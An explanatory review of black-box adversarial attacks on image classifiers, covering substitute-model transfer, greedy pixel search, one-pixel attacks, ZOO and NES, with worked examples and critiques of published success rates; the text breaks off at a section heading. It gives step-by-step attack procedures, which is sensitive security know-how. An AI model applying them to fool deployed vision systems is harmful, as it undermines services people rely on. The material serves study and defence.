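# Black-box attacks on classifiers using output probabilities, and how adversarial examples transfer between models

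## Attacks that see only a classifier's outputs

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, within a set limit, so that the classifier picks a wrong label. The original and altered pictures usually look alike to a person. Early researchers mostly assumed that the attacker had full access to the model's internals. Companies that sell predictions over the internet keep those internals private, so other researchers study what an attacker can do without that access. They call these attacks black-box attacks, and the model under attack the target model.

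Attackers who see only a classifier's outputs have two main methods. They can send altered images to the target, read the probabilities it returns, and keep the alterations that help, as greedy pixel search does. Or they can build the adversarial example on a model of their own, called a surrogate, or on several at once, called an ensemble, and hope that the example transfers, meaning that the target makes the same mistake.

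### Logits, probabilities and loss

The last layer of a neural-network classifier produces one real number per class, the logit $Z_i(x)$ for class $i$ on input $x$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the largest probability. If the logits for cat, dog and fox are 5, 3 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.876, 0.119 and 0.006, so the predicted label is "cat".

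Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower a loss, typically the cross-entropy $-\log F_y(x)$, where $y$ is the true class. For the cat picture, the loss is about 0.13. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes $x$ to raise the loss. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack is harder because the model must predict a particular wrong class.

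### How much the attacker may change

Without a limit the problem is trivial, since anyone can replace a cat with a dog. The limit is the perturbation budget, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three measures in wide use:

- $L_\infty$, the largest change to any single value in the image. Every pixel may move, but none by more than the budget.
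- $L_2$, the square root of the total squared change. Many tiny changes can fit under it, or a few big ones.
- $L_0$, the number of changed pixels, however large each change is. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once if any of its three colour values differs.

These budgets don't convert into one another. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. Shifting every value by 8 on the usual 0–255 scale, or 0.031 on a 0–1 scale, alters all 50,176 pixels and gives an $L_2$ change of about 12 on the 0–1 scale. Turning a single black pixel white gives an $L_2$ change of only 1.7, but the largest possible $L_\infty$ change. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which measure is best, and note that none matches human perception perfectly.

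### Levels of access

"Black-box" covers several different situations. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 attacks on image classifiers and sorts them by what the target model returns.

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how the loss responds to a small change in each input value. An attacker with less access can query the model and get the scores for all classes. This happens when the list of classes is short, or when the model runs on the attacker's own machine inside an encrypted enclave, in which case queries may also be unlimited. Commercial services more often return only the top $k$ scores. Clarifai's models, for instance, return at most 200. Suya and colleagues found just one attack designed for the top-$k$ case, even though it is common in practice. A label-only attacker sees only the predicted class, as with a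 face-recognition tool that reports match or no match.

The last kind of attacker cannot query the target at all before sending the final input, such as someone writing malware for a filter they can't test against. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, call this the "no-box" setting, and the attacker relies mainly on transfer. This position need not be weak, because the attacker may know a lot about the target's training data. Suya and colleagues also sort attacks by this knowledge, and most of the no-query attacks in their survey use surrogates trained on the same data as the target or very similar data. Someone attacking a private commercial model would seldom have such data.

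### Why probabilities are as good as logits

Cross-entropy looks only at the true class. Many attacks lower a more direct quantity, the margin loss, which for an untargeted attack is

$$m(x) = Z_y(x) - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i(x)$$

While $m$ is positive the model still gets the picture right, and below zero it gets it wrong. (The targeted version subtracts the wanted class's logit from the best of the others.) As written, it needs logits, which services don't normally publish. But taking the log of the softmax gives

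$$\log F_i(x) = Z_i(x) - \log \sum_j e^{Z_j(x)}$$

and the second term, the normaliser, is the same for every class. Subtract one class's log-probability from another's and it cancels:

$$\log F_y(x) - \log F_i(x) = Z_y(x) - Z_i(x)$$

In the cat example, the logit margin is 5 − 3 = 2, and log 0.876 − log 0.119 is also 2, up to rounding. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) give this derivation in *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks*. The probabilities don't reveal the individual logits, because log-probabilities match them only up to a constant that differs from image to image (*Data-Free Model Extraction*, 2020). That constant cancels when the margin is computed.

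Chen and colleagues had already replaced probabilities with their logs, on weaker grounds. They argued that the log preserves the order of the classes and keeps one dominant class from obscuring the rest. The second point matters a good deal in practice. Suppose the top logit is 20 and the runner-up climbs from 10 to 12. The runner-up's probability rises only from roughly 0.00005 to 0.0003, but the margin between the two log probabilities drops from 10 to 8, so an attacker watching the margin can tell that the last change helped.

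An untargeted attacker needs only the top two scores to compute the margin, as long as the true class still ranks first. A targeted attacker needs the score of the target class, which may rank too low to appear in a top-$k$ reply. If the classifier returns only labels, the attacker learns the sign of the margin but not its size.

The equality is exact in theory, but it assumes the probabilities are reported with enough digits. Liu and colleagues had trouble with networks trained by defensive distillation, a defence that pushes the top probability to almost exactly 1 and the others to almost exactly 0. Because the log of zero is infinite, they added a small constant to every probability. Even then, using probabilities in place of logits gave a success rate of about 20% on one such network. Adding random noise to the image at each step raised it above 85%. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes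 another defence, which multiplies all the logits by a positive number that varies from query to query. This changes the margin but not the predicted class.

### Gradient-sign attacks

Transfer attacks begin with a white-box attack on the surrogate, and the standard choices descend from the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With loss $J$ and an $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, it takes one step:

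$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Each value in the image moves by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss. If the loss were exactly linear in the input, no other change within the budget could raise it more.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small steps can change a classifier's output so much. Take a score $w^\top x$ with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$ (a different $m$ from the margin). Moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. With 150,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and $\epsilon$ = 0.004, about one brightness level out of 255, the shift is 6, enough to overturn most decisions. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the score by about 0.015. Because the direction of the change matters far more than its size, an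 attacker without the target's gradient looks for a stand-in.

In tests on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, one step with $\epsilon$ = 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a neural network with "maxout" units to 89.4%. This $\epsilon$ lets each pixel change by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, though people can still read the digits.

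The iterated form takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) gives it as

$$x_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_N + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_N, y))\}$$

where the clipping pulls every value back to within $\epsilon$ of the original. Real networks are only roughly linear, so fresh gradients help, at least against the model that supplies them.

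Whether a step computed on the surrogate also hurts the target depends on how far their gradients point the same way. Gradient alignment measures this as the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's loss gradient $g_s$ and the target's $g_t$ at the same input:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g_s \cdot g_t}{\|g_s\|\,\|g_t\|}$$

The cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the surrogate's and target's loss gradients is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the attacker moves a short distance $r$ along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about $r\,\|g_t\|\cos\theta$, where $g_t$ is the target's gradient. The rise therefore depends on both how well the gradients align and how steep the target's loss is. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies both among the conditions that explain transfer. The approximation is good only for short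 steps, and computing the cosine requires white-box access to both models, so it is more useful to researchers than to attackers.

### Measuring success

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal. Papers differ on which inputs they count. Liu and colleagues include every test image, even those the model already misclassified, whereas the attacks that Suya and colleagues surveyed start from images the model classifies correctly. If every image is counted, an untargeted attack that changes nothing has a 10% success rate against a model with 90% accuracy.

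The query count is the number of inputs the attacker submits to the target before succeeding or giving up. Averaging it over only the successes can be misleading, because an attack that gives up on every hard image will seem to need few queries.

Transfer rates need the most care. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, defines the rate as a conditional probability: among inputs that both models classify correctly and on which the attack fools the surrogate, how often does it also fool the target? Other work uses a joint rate, the share of all inputs on which the whole chain of events happens. Here is an invented case with two surrogates and one target:

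| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Images attacked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both models right on the original | 800 | 800 |
| Of those, attack fools the surrogate | 400 | 760 |
| Of those, it also fools the target | 200 | 304 |
| Conditional transfer rate | 50% | 40% |
| Joint transfer rate | 20% | 30.4% |

A has the higher conditional rate and B has the higher joint rate. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny prefers the conditional rate because the joint rate also depends on the accuracy of both models and the strength of the attack on the surrogate, which makes settings harder to compare. That seems right for someone studying what two models share, but an attacker with only 1,000 pictures would still choose B. The two rates differ most when the surrogate resists attack, as it does after adversarial training (training on adversarial examples to make a model harder to fool).

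### The first transfers

People were fooling classifiers long before deep learning. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace such attacks back to spammers who added characters to their emails to get past filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first observed that adversarial examples transfer from one neural network to another. They split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000, trained networks on each, and searched for the smallest $L_2$ change that made a given network fail.

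Adversarial examples built on a network trained on the first half of the data always fooled that network, but fooled a network of the same design trained on the second half only 5.9% of the time. That is not much, since the second network misclassified 2.1% of unaltered test images and 2.4% of images with random noise of similar size. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the changes from a typical size of 0.062 to 0.1 (with white as 1), the rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for random noise. For a network with different layer sizes trained on the same half, it rose from 26.2% to 98%. These were three small networks without convolutional layers, so the exact figures don't generalise, but the pattern makes sense because a minimal change stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary, and the target's boundary is in a slightly different place. Carlini and Wagner later added a setting to their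 loss that makes the attack continue past the surrogate's boundary until the margin is well below zero.

Szegedy and colleagues had the training data for both networks. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, dropped that assumption and allowed themselves only the labels that a target returns. The attacker collects a small seed set, say ten handwritten examples of each digit, asks the target to label them, and trains a "substitute" (their word for a surrogate) on the answers. The next step is to choose better questions. For each training point $x$ with label $c$, the attacker adds a new point

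$$x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x F_c(x))$$

where $F$ is the substitute and $\lambda$ a step size. The new points lie in directions where the substitute's answer changes fastest, which is where it most needs the target's opinion. The attacker has these labelled too, retrains, and repeats. Each round doubles the set, so 100 seeds become 6,400 after six rounds. Querying with random noise instead didn't work, as the substitutes failed to learn from it. Finally the attacker runs a gradient-sign attack on the substitute and sends the results to the target.

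At $\epsilon$ = 0.3, 84.24% of the examples succeeded against a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained and hosted. When the seeds were digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, 78.72% succeeded, although that substitute classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly. A substitute evidently doesn't have to be a good classifier. However, the perturbation budget was large, and MetaMind's model already misread about 5% of unaltered digits. Papernot and colleagues also say that the substitute's architecture has limited impact, but this understates the effect in their own results. Across nine designs tried on a local target, transfer rates ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%, and the best result came from an exact copy of the target's design.

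A follow-up paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016), reduced the number of queries to 800 by extending only a random sample of points in later rounds. It also tested transfer between different kinds of model. Decision trees were easily fooled, misclassifying between 47.20% and 89.29% of the examples, depending on which kind of model the examples came from. A neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%. Some of that spread may come from the size of the changes, because the attack on decision trees made much smaller changes than the other attacks did.

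Chen and colleagues object to substitute models because adversarial examples built on a substitute can fail to fool the target. An attacker who can see the target's scores can avoid this problem by searching for adversarial examples on the target itself.

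## Greedy search over pixels: the first demonstrations

*Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) presented an early attack of this kind. The attack tests changes to single pixels, measures the probability that the target model still gives to the true class, and alters the pixels whose changes lower that probability most. The attacker does not need to train a surrogate model.

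They tested the attack on MNIST and four other public image collections. SVHN holds digits from photographs of house numbers. CIFAR-10 and STL10 hold colour photographs of objects in ten classes, at 32 by 32 and 96 by 96 pixels respectively. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and they cropped its photographs to 224 by 224 pixels. They trained networks of two designs, Network-in-Network and VGG, for every collection except ImageNet, for which they used four VGG networks that other people had trained.

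### Critical pixels

Before building the search, they checked whether changing one pixel could ever be enough to fool the network. They call a pixel critical if changing it alone makes the network misclassify an image that it had classified correctly. They first normalise the images, so values run from negative to positive. Their test then picks a pixel at random, replaces each of its colour values with $p$ or $-p$ to match the original sign, and checks the label. It repeats this with other pixels, and the number of trials is half the number of pixels in the image. The test uses no probabilities, so it is a label-only attack.

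With $p$ = 100, almost 80% of randomly chosen pixels in CIFAR-10 images were critical. This figure overstates the practical risk because, as the paper acknowledges, some values of $p$ take a pixel outside the valid range for an image, so an attacker couldn't save the result as a picture file and upload it. But even with $p$ = 1, changing a single pixel sometimes changed the predicted class, in one case from automobile to truck and in another from cat to dog.

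Critical pixels were rarer in MNIST, where most pixels are background, and in STL10, where each pixel is a smaller part of the picture. For ImageNet, they instead changed random sets of 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the image, and allowed up to 5,000 tries per image. Larger values of $p$ again made the attack easier.

### The local search, step by step

To keep the final image valid, the attacker has to choose pixels more carefully. The main attack does this by greedy local search, with settings that they kept fixed across datasets:

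1. Pick 10% of the pixels at random as candidates.
2. For each candidate, copy the current image, set that pixel to $p$ times the sign of its value, send the copy to the target and note the true class's probability.
3. Rank the candidates by that probability and keep the $t$ = 5 that left it lowest.
4. In the current image, multiply the colour values of those five pixels by $r$ = 1.5. If a value leaves the valid range, wrap it round to the other end by adding or subtracting the width of the range.
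5. Query the new image, and stop if the true class no longer ranks first.
6. Otherwise, take every pixel within $d$ = 5 rows and columns of the five just changed. These are the candidates for the next round.

The search stops after 150 rounds, so it can change at most 750 pixels. After changing a pixel, it excludes that pixel for the next 30 rounds. The method is greedy because it takes the most promising pixels each round and never undoes a choice, and local because after the first round it considers only pixels near earlier changes.

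Of the network's outputs, the attacker needs only the true class's probability and the top label. Because the raw probability barely changes when the network is very confident, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan adjust $p$ during the attack, raising it when the average probability in the trials is close to one and lowering it when that average falls below about 0.3.

The trial change in step 2 and the real change in step 4 are different operations. If pixel values run from −0.5 to 0.5, multiplying by 1.5 pushes any value above 1/3 past the top of the range, and it wraps round to become dark. A value between −1/3 and 1/3 moves by at most 1/6, and zero doesn't change. So the trials find pixels that affect the network's output, but they don't test the change the attacker will make. The trial images may also be invalid, since $p$ has no upper limit, though the image at the end of each round is always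 valid.

### One round on a small image

This example uses a grey image of 4 by 4 pixels with values from −0.5 to 0.5. The network correctly gives "cat" a probability of 0.90. To keep the example small, the search tries five pixels, changes two per round ($t$ = 2), looks one pixel in each direction ($d$ = 1) and uses $p$ = 0.5. All the probabilities are invented.

| Pixel (row, column) | Value | Trial value | Probability of "cat" in the trial |
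|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| (2, 3) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| (1, 4) | −0.10 | −0.50 | 0.81 |
| (1, 2) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| (4, 4) | −0.30 | −0.50 | 0.89 |

The search keeps (3, 1) and (2, 3). Multiplying by 1.5 takes the first from 0.20 to 0.30 and the second from 0.40 to 0.60. The second value is out of range, so it wraps to −0.40, and a pixel that the trial made slightly brighter is now dark. Suppose the attacker queries the new image and "cat" now gets 0.58. It still ranks first, so the search continues. The squares around the two changed pixels together cover 13 pixels, and excluding those two leaves 11 candidates for the next round. This round used six queries, five for the trials and one for the check.

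The printed algorithm instead sorts the trial images by *descending* probability of the true class and keeps the first $t$, which here would be (4, 4) and (1, 2), the two pixels that matter least. This must be a mistake, because the same passage describes pixels that cause a larger decrease as more useful. The published version, *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2017), repeats it and also reverses the order in the targeted attack it adds.

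Programmers have followed the attack's aim rather than the sort order printed in the paper. Royal Bank of Canada's *advertorch / attacks / localsearch.py*, the file for this attack in the public library AdverTorch, sorts in ascending order. Unlike the paper's version, it runs only 10 rounds by default, tries at most 128 pixels in each, and starts every round from the original image, so changes never build up. A network that withstands the AdverTorch default has faced a much weaker attack than the published one. Foolbox's *Score-based attacks*, the manual page of another library, lists defaults that match the paper's: 150 rounds, five pixels per round and $r$ = 1.5.

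### How many queries

An ImageNet crop has 50,176 pixels, so the first round takes about 5,000 trial queries. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan bound each later round at $2d \times 2d \times t = 500$ queries. A square that reaches five pixels each way is 11 pixels wide, which would raise the bound to 605, but overlap between squares reduces the number of queries. Over 150 rounds, the total is roughly 80,000 queries, including one check per round.

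Successful attacks stopped well before that point. On one ImageNet network, the search changed an average of 0.43% of the pixels, or about 216. At five pixels per round, that is about 43 rounds and up to 26,000 queries. For a CIFAR-10 network, where the search changed about 38 pixels, the same calculation gives up to about 3,600 queries.

These are estimates because Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan don't report a measured query count in either version of the paper. In the 2017 version, they say that the number of changed pixels bounds the average number of queries, but that can't be right, since the first round on ImageNet uses about 5,000 queries to change five pixels. They do report that a successful ImageNet attack took between 10 and 74 seconds on one graphics processor, depending on the network.

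### Success rates

The paper gives each network's error rate before and after the attack, which flatters the attack wherever the network was already making many mistakes. On ImageNet the four networks misclassified between 46% and 59% of unaltered images. To get the success rate on images that the network had right, subtract the original error from the new one and divide by the original accuracy. For the network named VGG CNN-S, the error rose from 58.27% to 93.59%, so the rate is

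$$\frac{93.59 - 58.27}{100 - 58.27} \approx 85\%$$

For the 19-layer VGG, the error rate rose from 46.40% to 72.07%, which gives a success rate of only 48%. The conversion assumes that images the network already misclassified stay misclassified. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) lists success rates of 91.39% and 97.32% for this attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which match the conversion exactly.

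The next table shows all the converted results alongside those of the baseline, a one-step gradient-sign attack. Batch normalisation is a common training technique that keeps a network's internal values on a standard scale. The paper has no results for MNIST without batch normalisation or for ImageNet with it.

| Success on correctly classified images (%) | Local search, with batch norm. | Gradient sign, with batch norm. | Local search, without | Gradient sign, without |
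|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Network-in-Network | 91 | 1 | – | – |
| MNIST, VGG | 93 | 0 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network | 97 | 67 | 97 | 92 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 97 | 0 | 97 | 89 |
| SVHN, Network-in-Network | 97 | 43 | 92 | 72 |
| SVHN, VGG | 80 | 0 | 87 | 75 |
| STL10, Network-in-Network | 40 | 36 | 27 | 80 |
| STL10, VGG | 53 | 0 | 28 | 85 |
| ImageNet, VGG CNN-S | – | – | 85 | 65 |
| ImageNet, VGG CNN-M | – | – | 79 | 70 |
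| ImageNet, VGG CNN-M 2048 | – | – | 83 | 72 |
| ImageNet, 19-layer VGG | – | – | 48 | 72 |

The local search changed about 2% of the pixels in MNIST images, 3% to 5% in CIFAR-10 and SVHN, about 1% in STL10 and about 0.5% in ImageNet. STL10 was the hardest dataset for it. Image size alone doesn't explain this, because the search did better on ImageNet, whose images are much larger.

### Did it beat the gradient-sign attack?

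Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan conclude that their attack is more effective than the gradient-sign attack, even though that attack has full access to the network. Theirs is more effective in 15 of the 18 comparisons, but much less effective in the other three, which are on the two STL10 networks without batch normalisation and the 19-layer VGG.

The wins are also less impressive than they look, because in five of them the baseline fooled almost nothing, and on four networks it fooled nothing. Moving every value in an image by 0.2 would normally cause at least a few borderline images to be misclassified, so a success rate of zero looks more like a problem with the set-up than real robustness. One possible cause is that the gradient was uninformative near the original images. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes robust training methods that hide the gradient by leaving a sharp-edged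 plateau around each image. These networks had no such training, but a similar plateau would make a small gradient step fail while still allowing a large change to one pixel to succeed.

On MNIST, a simpler explanation is that the choice of budget for the baseline decided the result to some extent. The local search changed about 2.2% of the pixels, and the average change over all pixels was about 0.2 in normalised units, so each altered pixel changed by about 9 units on average. The range from black to white must be at least that wide, so the baseline's budget of $\epsilon$ = 0.2 was at most about 2% of the range. Goodfellow and colleagues had used a budget of 25% of the range on the same digits. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan say they chose 0.2 because it was the smallest value at which the baseline began to compete, and that larger values fool more images.

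They also say that their attack adds less noise in many cases, but this depends on the measure. For VGG CNN-S, the local search changed each value by 0.29 on average, against 1.00 for the baseline. However, it concentrated this change in a few hundred pixels, each of which changed by about 67 units. Its changes were at least four times as large as the baseline's when measured by $L_2$, and the gap was far wider by $L_\infty$.

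The gradient-sign baseline was weak in any case because it takes only one step. A fair test of the claim would use projected gradient descent, an iterated relative of that attack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *Sparse-RS* that projected gradient descent gives accurate estimates of robustness under $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ budgets. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) compared a later score-only attack with projected gradient descent and found that the score-only attack had comparable success only in some settings, and with more queries.

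The paper's conclusion that batch normalisation makes networks somewhat more resilient also relies on the same doubtful baseline. The local search did clearly *better* against the batch-normalised network in three of the six pairs, clearly worse in one, and about equally well in the two CIFAR-10 pairs.

One working attack is enough to show, even without a baseline, that an attacker can succeed without gradients or a surrogate, and this attack worked to some degree on all 18 networks. However, the success rates ranged from 27% to 97% across a few designs that the experimenters picked, and the experiment gives no way to predict where in that range another network would fall. The researchers also ran the search on their own machines, where they had exact probabilities, no limit on queries and no need for the trial images to be valid. Someone attacking a commercial service would have none of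 these advantages.

### Stronger goals, and what the search finds

Many systems show several guesses, so the attacker may want to push the true class out of the top $k$. On a CIFAR-10 network, the success rate was 97% for $k$ = 1, 79% for $k$ = 2, 69% for $k$ = 3 and 59% for $k$ = 4, while the number of changed pixels rose from about 33 to about 74. For targeted attacks, the search maximises the target class's probability. Success on CIFAR-10 averaged about 40%, ranging from 21% when the target class was "frog" to 72% for "bird".

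Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan describe the search as a rough substitute for the gradient. They checked this on ImageNet with saliency maps, which rank pixels by how strongly the true class's probability responds to a tiny change in each. The top tenth of pixels by saliency contained 23% of the pixels that the search changed, compared with the 10% expected from random choice. They report that an overlap this large is extremely unlikely by chance. But their calculation treats about 200 pixels as independent draws, and the search picks pixels in clusters, so the evidence is weaker than the calculation implies. More than three quarters of the changed pixels fell outside the top tenth, so the search is at best a loose approximation to following the gradient.

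They also trained several variants of a CIFAR-10 Network-in-Network, with different learning rates, filter sizes or numbers of layers, and tested the finished examples on them. Between 25% and 43% of the examples that fooled the original also fooled a variant. That rate is modest for such similar networks, and some of it may be ordinary error, because a variant will misclassify some unmodified images that the original gets right. The stopping rule probably also reduces transfer, because it leaves each example just past the original network's decision boundary, as Szegedy and colleagues' smallest changes did.

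Adversarial training on these examples improved resistance to new ones by only 1 to 2 percentage points on average. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan thought this was because the altered images, with their few extreme pixels, don't resemble the original data, but they give few details of the experiment. Croce and Hein later found that adversarial training against $L_2$ changes partly reduces the success of few-pixel attacks. But Croce and colleagues still drove the error rates of two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks above 80% by changing only 24 pixels per image. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan thought that monitoring queries might work better than adversarial training, since thousands of near-identical images are an obvious sign of an attack.

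### Changing a single pixel

In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) returned to single-pixel changes and searched for them systematically. Each change consists of five numbers: two coordinates and three colour values. Their search method, differential evolution, starts with 400 random candidates. In each generation, it creates 400 new ones, each by combining three randomly chosen members of the population. It compares each new candidate only with its own parent and keeps the one that does more for the attacker's goal. This keeps the population varied, so the search is less likely to get stuck than a greedy one. The search runs for up to 100 generations and needs only the classifier's output probabilities.

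The best-known result is that changing one pixel fools a network on about 70% of images. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, gives the figure as 70.97%. The current version of Su and colleagues' paper gives 63.5% to 72.9%, depending on the network. However, these rates come from a modified CIFAR-10 test set, which includes rotated and blurred pictures and some with bad pixels already added, and the researchers also attacked images that the networks had misclassified. The better figures to quote are those for correctly classified images from the original test set, which were 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4%. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), a follow-up that uses the same search, also counts only images that the network first classified correctly. On ImageNet, Su and colleagues attacked 150 images on one older network, AlexNet, and succeeded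 on 16%.

Random search alone achieves much of this success. On the modified test set, random one-pixel changes fooled the three networks on 49.7%, 41.7% and 15.6% of images, which fits the earlier finding that critical pixels are common. It is hard to say how much differential evolution adds, because Su and colleagues describe the random baseline inconsistently, both as 100 tries per image and as using the same 80,000 evaluations as their own method.

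The attack also takes many queries, on average 12,400 to 20,000 on CIFAR-10 and 25,600 on ImageNet. An attacker could instead use 8,192 queries to try every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image in each of the eight extreme colours, where red, green and blue are each fully on or fully off. Croce and Hein's CornerSearch begins this way and, if no single pixel works, combines pixels that did well alone. It succeeded on 99.56% of CIFAR-10 images and changed 2.75 pixels on average, compared with 38.4 for the local search.

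Su and colleagues compared their results with those of the local search, listing 35.2% success with one pixel and 97.89% with 33. The 97.89% is an error rate that includes images the network misclassified before the attack. Excluding those images gives a success rate of 97.5%, so the mistake makes little difference here, but on ImageNet it would turn 48% into 72%.

One-pixel attacks also bear on why adversarial examples exist. In the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues, tiny changes to thousands of values add up. Su and colleagues suggest that this accumulation may not be needed to explain the weakness, since changing one pixel was often enough. With the weights of 0.01 from the earlier example, moving one colour pixel by half its range would shift a score by only 0.015. So when one pixel changes the label, either that pixel has far more influence than average or the image was already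 close to the boundary. Vulnerability to one-pixel attacks may also be fairly separate from vulnerability to ordinary ones, since *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* points out that a network can have either without the other.

A single changed pixel can be easy to see, because attacks on CIFAR-10 changed it by an average of 123 to 145 levels out of 255 in each colour. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) reduced the average change to 19 levels by altering five pixels instead of one.

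Later attacks still search over pixels but choose them differently. *GreedyPixel* (2025) uses a surrogate to decide which pixels to try first. *Sparse-RS* starts from a random set of pixels, swaps some of them at random, and keeps a swap only if it lowers the margin. SimBA and the Square Attack use similar random searches under $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ budgets. With 50 changed pixels and at most 10,000 queries per image, *Sparse-RS* raised the error rates of two standard ImageNet networks to 98.2% and 95.8%. CornerSearch would need about 400,000 queries on an image of that size just to finish its first stage.

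## Query-cost experiments with other score-only searches

The 2016 local search needs up to about 26,000 queries for an ImageNet picture because it tests pixels one at a time. Later score-only attacks need far fewer, and the best now average under 100 on some networks. Some use the scores to estimate the target's gradient and follow it, much as a white-box attacker would. Others try changes without estimating the gradient.

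### One input value at a time

Chen and colleagues took the gradient route in 2017 with ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, which means optimising a function without its derivatives. To find how input value $i$ affects the result, the attacker nudges it up and down by a small amount $h$ and compares the two answers:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ is a change to value $i$ alone, and $f$ is the squared $L_2$ norm of the whole change plus a multiple of the margin loss. Each estimate takes two queries, so one full gradient for a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, takes 301,056 queries. An attack may need hundreds of gradients.

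In each iteration, ZOO therefore picks 128 values at random, estimates their slopes and updates only those, without ever computing a full gradient. On large images it searches over a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges the pattern to full size, which cuts the number of unknowns to 3,072. For difficult images it later refines the pattern to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128, and samples most often from the regions that have changed most.

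Chen and colleagues tested ZOO's untargeted attack on 150 ImageNet images that Inception v3 classified correctly. It succeeded on 88.9% of them, with an average $L_2$ change of 1.20. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack succeeded on all of them, with an average of 0.37. ZOO had no fixed perturbation budget, but each run stopped after 1,500 iterations. Chen and colleagues point out that this amounts to 192,000 slope estimates, fewer than the 268,203 values in an Inception v3 input. However, each estimate takes two queries, so the total is 384,000 queries. They also tried one deliberately hard targeted attack, which aimed to get an image of a bagel classified as a "grand piano". It first succeeded after about 3.9 million queries, and it failed without the gradual refinement.

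The small size of the nudge, $h$ = 0.0001, also causes problems in practice. It is about a fortieth of one brightness level, so an ordinary 8-bit image file can't store it. It also changes the scores so little that rounding, or the noise some defences add, can hide the change.

### Random directions

Nudging every value at once, in a random direction, gives some information about all of them. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, do this with natural evolution strategies, or NES. They draw $n$ directions $u_i$ of Gaussian noise, query the image on both sides along each, and compute

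$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[F(x+\sigma u_i) - F(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

where $F$ is the probability of the class the attacker wants and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. A direction that raises the probability enters the sum with a positive weight, and one that lowers it enters with a negative weight. Averaged over many draws, the sum points along the gradient. The attacker then takes a signed step, clips the image to the $L_\infty$ budget and starts again.

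Each gradient estimate is very poor. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 trial images per step, in 25 opposite pairs. With 25 random directions among 268,203 values, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about $\sqrt{25/268{,}203}$, or 0.01. The attack still works because the useful part accumulates over hundreds of steps while the errors mostly cancel.

An attack can also succeed with a rough gradient. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) ran a one-step gradient-sign attack using the correct sign for a random 20% of the gradient values and random signs for the rest. With $\epsilon$ = 0.05, the network still misclassified more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images, though that figure includes images it would have misclassified without the attack.

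The main NES test was a targeted attack on Inception v3 with $\epsilon$ = 0.05, 1,000 images and randomly chosen target classes. With a limit of one million queries, it succeeded on 99.2% of the images and used a median of 11,550 queries. When Ilyas and colleagues let the attacker see only the top class and its score, success fell to 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624. With only the top label, the attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries. In both restricted versions, the attacker starts from an image of the target class and gradually moves it towards the original image while keeping the target class as the top prediction.

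### Reusing what the attacker knows

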